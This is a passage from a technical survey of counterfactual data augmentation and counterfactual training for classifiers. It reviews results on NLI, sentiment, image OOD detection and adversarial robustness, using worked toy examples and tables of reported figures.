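Suppose the toy classifier is trained on two pictures, a cow on grass at $(2, 1)$ and a camel on sand at $(-2, -1)$. Shape and background both predict the label perfectly. Editing only the animal in each picture adds a camel on grass at $(-2, 1)$ and a cow on sand at $(2, -1)$. Each background now appears once with each animal, and a least-squares fit to the four pictures gives the background a weight of zero.

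The same mechanism can hide a stable feature. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the premise, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", and the new hypothesis contradicts the premise.

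If "near" happened to be common in true hypotheses, this pair weakens that spurious cue, because the word now appears once with each label. But "two" also appears once with each label, so the edit makes it look equally useless. The number is a stable feature, since a hypothesis about three children would also contradict the premise, but training only on pairs like this one gives a model no signal to use it.

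Joshi and He analyse the problem with a linear model. Each feature $i$ has unit variance around a mean of $+\mu_i$ for one label and $-\mu_i$ for the other. The squared means of the stable features add up to 1, as do those of the spurious features. Editors move some of the stable features to the other label's mean, and these account for a share $a$ of the stable total. Least-squares training on unlimited data then gives feature $i$ the following weight:

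| Training data | Edited stable features | Other stable features | Spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | – | $\mu_i/3$ | $\mu_i/3$ |
| All stable features edited | $\mu_i/2$ | – | 0 |
| Share $a$ edited | $\mu_i/(1+a)$ | 0 | 0 |

Complete edits produce the ideal model. Now suppose the spurious features stop depending on the label. The outputs of the model trained only on originals then differ from the ideal ones by a mean squared error of $1/6$. With incomplete edits, the error is $(1-a)/(2(1+a))$. If editors cover only a fifth of the stable total, this comes to $1/3$, twice the error without any edits. (These formulas put the break-even point at $a = 0.5$, whereas the paper's proposition gives 0.767.)

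### Gains on film reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite about 2,500 film reviews. The workers had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Each revision took roughly five minutes and cost \$0.65.

The researchers then compared models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions. The table shows percentage accuracy for BERT and a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions.

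| Test data | Bi-LSTM, originals | Bi-LSTM, pairs | BERT, originals | BERT, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 80.4 | 81.5 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Revised film reviews | 59.6 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 65.9 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Tweets | 55.3 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The large gains on revised reviews may partly reflect familiarity with the editors' style, since BERT could learn to tell revisions from originals with 77.3% accuracy. The results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence because no one had edited those texts. Training on pairs gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of model and these three sources.

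The weights of a linear classifier suggest why. The classifier gave "romantic" a positive weight and "horror" a negative one when trained only on the original reviews. Editors had no reason to change a film's genre, so these words appeared equally often with both labels in the combined data and stopped predicting sentiment.

### No gain, or harm, in natural language inference

Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit premises and hypotheses from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on descriptions of scenes. Training BERT on a mix of 8,300 original and edited pairs, instead of 8,300 originals, raised its accuracy on edited premises from 44.6% to 64.6% but lowered its accuracy on unedited pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. The researchers did not test these models on text from a different source.

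*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared counterfactually edited training data with the same amount of ordinary data, using RoBERTa and testing on MNLI, a more varied dataset than SNLI. Adding 6,600 edited pairs to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI. But training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs worked just as well, so the improvement came from having more data, not from the edits themselves.

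The augmented set was also less varied, because an edit repeats most of the original sentence. It had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. If an edit takes a crowd worker about as long as a new example, as Bowman and colleagues found, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits.

On one test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, models trained on the augmented set did worse than models trained on either the ordinary set or the 1,700 originals alone. The added phrase introduces a negation but doesn't change the correct label. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction.

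Joshi and He confirmed this by counting labels. Among hypotheses with a negation word, the share of contradictions was higher in the augmented data than in the original data, presumably because inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. Accuracy on the same test was 49.6% after training on augmented data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

They also sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 1,400 examples each time. The table shows percentage accuracy on different types of edit.

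| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on word replacements or insertions improved accuracy on edits of the same kind and lowered it on the other kinds shown, as the linear model predicts. Training on phrase replacements, a broad category, transferred better. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text. There, training on word replacements also improved accuracy on changes of quantity, to 70.8% from 61.0% for training without edits.

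Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI, a new source, also rose as they included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples at 1,400. With the full range of types, augmented data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Compared with ordinary data, augmented data gave BERT higher accuracy on MNLI (60.2% against 59.7%) but gave RoBERTa, which had seen more text in pretraining, lower accuracy (70.0% against 73.8%).

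The film reviews may have given better results because reversing the sentiment of a whole review requires changing many expressions of opinion. Those edits probably cover more of the stable features than changing one word of a hypothesis does. All three studies used models far smaller than today's language models, and the comparison of BERT and RoBERTa suggests that stronger models might gain even less from such edits.

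### Edits written by language models

Joshi and He propose using generative models to suggest varied edits, which people then label. Wu and colleagues had already built such a generator, Polyjuice. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. It steers a language model towards the opposite sentiment while keeping the text similar to the original. The examples improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new sources, and in some settings worked better than edits written by people.

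Looser edits can cover more stable features, but they may also change incidental words, so the pair no longer isolates what determines the label. A language model may also repeat certain edits, such as always inserting "not", and these could become new spurious cues. The control used by Huang and colleagues is easy to adapt by asking the same language model for an equal number of ordinary labelled examples and checking whether the edits do better.

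### Who labels the counterfactual?

A classifier's own counterfactuals take no editing time, but they need labels. For the toy classifier $s = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and the cow at $(2, 1)$, the closest point on the decision boundary is $(0.8, -0.6)$. If we retrain a linear classifier so that the original cow scores 1 and this boundary point scores $-1$, 0 or 1, depending on its label, these two conditions determine both weights.

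| Label for $(0.8, -0.6)$ | New classifier | Score of the cow on sand, $(2, -2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Camel", the answer just across the boundary | $-0.2x_1 + 1.4x_2$ | −3.2 |
| Half cow, half camel | $0.3x_1 + 0.4x_2$ | −0.2 |
| "Cow", the true label | $0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2$ | 2.8 |

Training on the classifier's own answer makes the error worse, because it labels a cow's shape on sand as "camel". The half-and-half label leaves the boundary unchanged and only makes the classifier less confident. The true label fixes the error but overcorrects, so the new classifier would label a cow on very green grass at $(2, 3)$ a camel. Bringing the background weight close to zero would take more counterfactuals.

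In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method from Bender and colleagues, a person or another model judges whether each edit changed the true class. In the example above, the judge would say the animal is still a cow, and the corrected example would go into the training set. Judging edits takes less work than writing them, and the method focuses on features the classifier uses. However, the judge must not share the classifier's mistake.

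### Correcting overconfidence

Singla, Murali and colleagues, in *Augmentation by Counterfactual Explanation*, use graded labels like the half-and-half one. They wanted a classifier to be less certain about ambiguous and unfamiliar images while keeping its accuracy. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a generator that takes an image and a desired output, such as "60% cat, 40% dog", and returns a realistic version of the image to which the classifier gives that output.
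2. Use it to create a series of images for each of a random selection of training images, running from one class to another.
3. Label each new image with the output requested for it.
4. Fine-tune the classifier for a few epochs on a mixture of 70% real and 30% generated images.

The generator learns together with a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. After training, the discriminator also serves as an OOD detector, and the system does not classify images that the discriminator gives a low score.

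The tests used two kinds of OOD image. Some came from classes left out of training, such as wild animals for a classifier of cats and dogs, and the fine-tuned classifier had to flag these by its uncertainty. Others came from different datasets, and the discriminator flagged those. The table shows AUROC in per cent, and the last three columns are averages over two datasets. The ensemble combines five separately trained networks.

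| Training data | Unseen classes: original | Fine-tuned | Ensemble | Other datasets: original | Discriminator | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 88 | 89 | 99 | 95 | 97.5 | 98 |
| Digits 0 to 6 | 86 | 94 | 98 | 81 | 97.5 | 88 |
| Faces | 84 | 87 | 93 | 82.5 | 94 | 95.5 |
| Skin lesions | 67 | 72 | 88 | 65.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 |

The largest gains are on other datasets, where the score comes from the discriminator, not from training on counterfactuals. On unseen classes, which do test the fine-tuning, AUROC rose by one to eight points but was always lower than the ensemble's. The benefit at a fixed threshold varied widely. FPR95 fell from 98.8% to 65.6% on photographs of children, whom the face classifier had not seen. On unseen types of skin lesion, it fell only from 91.3% to 89.0%, while accuracy on known lesions dropped from 85.9% to 81.2%.

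Mixup is a useful comparison because it blends both images and their labels, producing graded labels without using explanations. Its AUROC on unseen classes was between 67% and 86%, lower than the fine-tuned classifier's on all four datasets. This suggests that realistic intermediate images provide a benefit beyond graded labels. But the mixup networks were trained from scratch, so fine-tuning the same classifier on blended images would be a stricter control.

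Singla and colleagues also report that their classifier resists FGSM, C&W and DeepFool attacks better than the original classifier did. They do not compare their method with adversarial training.

### Retraining on the most important patches

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)*, also call their training examples counterfactuals, although the label stays the same. A selector network learns which small patches of an image help most in predicting the correct label. XCR then removes or fades the less useful patches and trains the classifier on these images together with the originals. The selector learns from the true labels, not from the classifier, so the selected patches do not explain which parts of the image the classifier uses.

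The main test used CIFAR images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.0 | 72.9 | 0.153 |
| CIFAR-10, XCR | 96.3 | 80.6 | 0.062 |
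| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.8 | 50.5 | 0.239 |
| CIFAR-100, XCR | 85.0 | 56.5 | 0.095 |

The size of the gain is uncertain. The figures for ordinary training come from an earlier paper, and when Liu and colleagues re-ran one of that paper's other methods, they got 69.3% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images instead of the published 77.9%. In a second experiment with the same XCR settings, accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images was 81.0% instead of 85.0%. That experiment left out temperature scaling, but this can't explain the lower accuracy because temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence without changing its answers.

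Liu and colleagues also ran the random-mask control and report that XCR did better. This result supports choosing informative patches, but it isn't evidence that explaining a model makes it more robust, because the selector does not explain the classifier.

### Counterfactual Training, step by step

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate new counterfactuals throughout training instead of once at the end. Their main aim is to produce models whose counterfactuals are useful to people, such as loan applicants, and they treat resistance to attack as a welcome by-product. Each round works as follows:

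1. Choose a random subset of training inputs. For each input $x$ with label $y$, choose a target class $y^+$ at random and a real training example $x^+$ of that class.
2. Change $x$ by gradient descent until the model gives the target class a high enough probability, or until the permitted number of steps runs out.
3. From the path of this search, save the last point at which no feature has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. This point, $x_\varepsilon$, serves as an adversarial example and keeps the label $y$.
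4. If the search succeeded, save its end point as the counterfactual $x'$.
5. Update the model on ordinary training data and the saved points.

With $s_{y^+}$ for the model's score for the target class and $\ell$ for the classification loss, training minimises

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda_1\big[s_{y^+}(x') - s_{y^+}(x^+)\big] + \lambda_2\,\ell(f(x_\varepsilon),y) + \lambda_3\big[s_{y^+}(x')^2 + s_{y^+}(x^+)^2\big].$$

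The $\lambda_1$ term, called contrastive divergence, lowers the target score of the counterfactual and raises that of the real example. The $\lambda_2$ term is the usual adversarial training loss. The $\lambda_3$ term keeps the scores from growing without limit.

In the toy classifier, the contrastive term compares the counterfactual at $(0.8, -0.6)$ with a real camel at $(-2, -1)$. The counterfactual has most of a camel's background but still a cow's shape. The two points differ by 2.8 in shape and 0.4 in background, so the term raises the weight on shape seven times as much as the weight on background.

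The term only partly removes the model's reliance on the background. Once the weights are in the same ratio as in $4x_1 + 2x_2$, counterfactuals lie on the straight line between real cows and real camels, and the term no longer changes the balance between the features. This is the classifier from the previous section, which has a perfectly "realistic" gradient but still fails in open desert. A model's counterfactuals can therefore be plausible even though it still relies partly on unstable features.

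### Features that cannot change

A rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so a counterfactual that lowers her age is useless to her. Counterfactual Training lets the developer mark features as fixed or as able to move in only one direction, and the search for counterfactuals stays within these limits. In the contrastive term, the method also replaces the real example's value with the counterfactual's wherever reaching the real value would violate them.

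If the toy classifier's background is fixed, the search from $(2, 1)$ reaches the boundary at about $(-1.33, 1)$. The real camel's background is also set to 1 for the comparison, so the two points differ only in shape and the term raises only the weight on shape. Marking a spurious feature as fixed would therefore serve a similar purpose to RRR's masks, although Altmeyer and colleagues apply the rule to features like age.

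Altmeyer and colleagues prove that protecting a feature in this way lowers a linear classifier's sensitivity to it relative to the other features. The proof assumes that features are Gaussian and independent within each class, that each feature has the same variance in every class, and that at least one unprotected feature helps predict the label. Real data often violate the independence assumption. The researchers note that an unprotected feature may act as a proxy for a protected one.

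The experiments used small neural networks on four artificial datasets, four real tabular datasets and the MNIST digits. The table covers the five real datasets. The protected features are age in the tabular data and the top and bottom five rows of pixels in MNIST. Implausibility is the average distance from counterfactuals to real examples of the target class, and cost is the distance from counterfactuals to the original input. Sensitivity is the median size of standardised integrated gradients on the protected features.

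| Dataset | Reduction in implausibility (%) | Reduction in cost (%) | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| California housing | 10.7 | 44.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Credit card default | 10.1 | −18.2 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7 | 66.0 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| MNIST | 6.4 | −35.1 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

Protection worked perfectly on the credit card data but failed on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where sensitivity to age more than quadrupled. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the failure may have come from violated assumptions, interference from the other loss terms or an unsuitable baseline for integrated gradients.

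### How much of the gain is adversarial training?

On the real datasets, networks trained with the full method kept much more of their accuracy than ordinary networks under FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks, which could change each feature by up to 0.1. The accuracy of some ordinary networks fell almost to zero. Accuracy on unaltered data was mostly unaffected, with a substantial loss only on Give Me Some Credit.

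Pawelczyk and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to expect this gain. Where a model is approximately linear, a standard counterfactual search and an attack can return the same point, provided they use similar distance measures and the counterfactual doesn't have to meet further requirements, such as being plausible or keeping certain features fixed. Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive upper limits on how far apart the two results can be, and they checked these limits on real datasets. If the two points match and the true label has stayed the same, the counterfactual is an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense, and training on it with that label is adversarial training.

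The $\lambda_2$ term is designed to do this. Altmeyer and colleagues identify adversarial examples by the size of the change, not by whether the model misclassifies them, so a saved point is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough to preserve the true label. For the repaired toy classifier $s = 3x_1$, the search from $(2, 1)$ moves towards $(0, 1)$, where the animal stops looking like a cow. Points beyond $(0, 1)$ would be camels labelled "cow".

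In an ablation of the two main terms, training with either the adversarial or the contrastive term alone improved robustness, and the full method was the most consistent. The contrastive term therefore seems to add a benefit of its own. Part of its effect may still resemble adversarial training, because lowering the "camel" score of a counterfactual that is really a cow also corrects an error.

The ablation does not compare the methods with equal computation. Its adversarial-only version reuses points from a search towards a random class, whereas ordinary adversarial training looks for the most harmful change within the limit. Altmeyer and colleagues do not claim to outperform the best robust training methods. A fair comparison would run PGD adversarial training with the same number of gradient computations and then test both networks against AutoAttack.

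Including an attack that doesn't use gradients would be particularly important here. On the Adult data, the gradient-based counterfactual search reached its target for 99% of inputs with the ordinary network but only 68% after Counterfactual Training. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute such drops to the removal of nearby but implausible counterfactuals, and note that longer searches succeed more often. Gradient-based attacks might also fail because these counterfactuals are gone, or because the new network's gradients are harder to follow.
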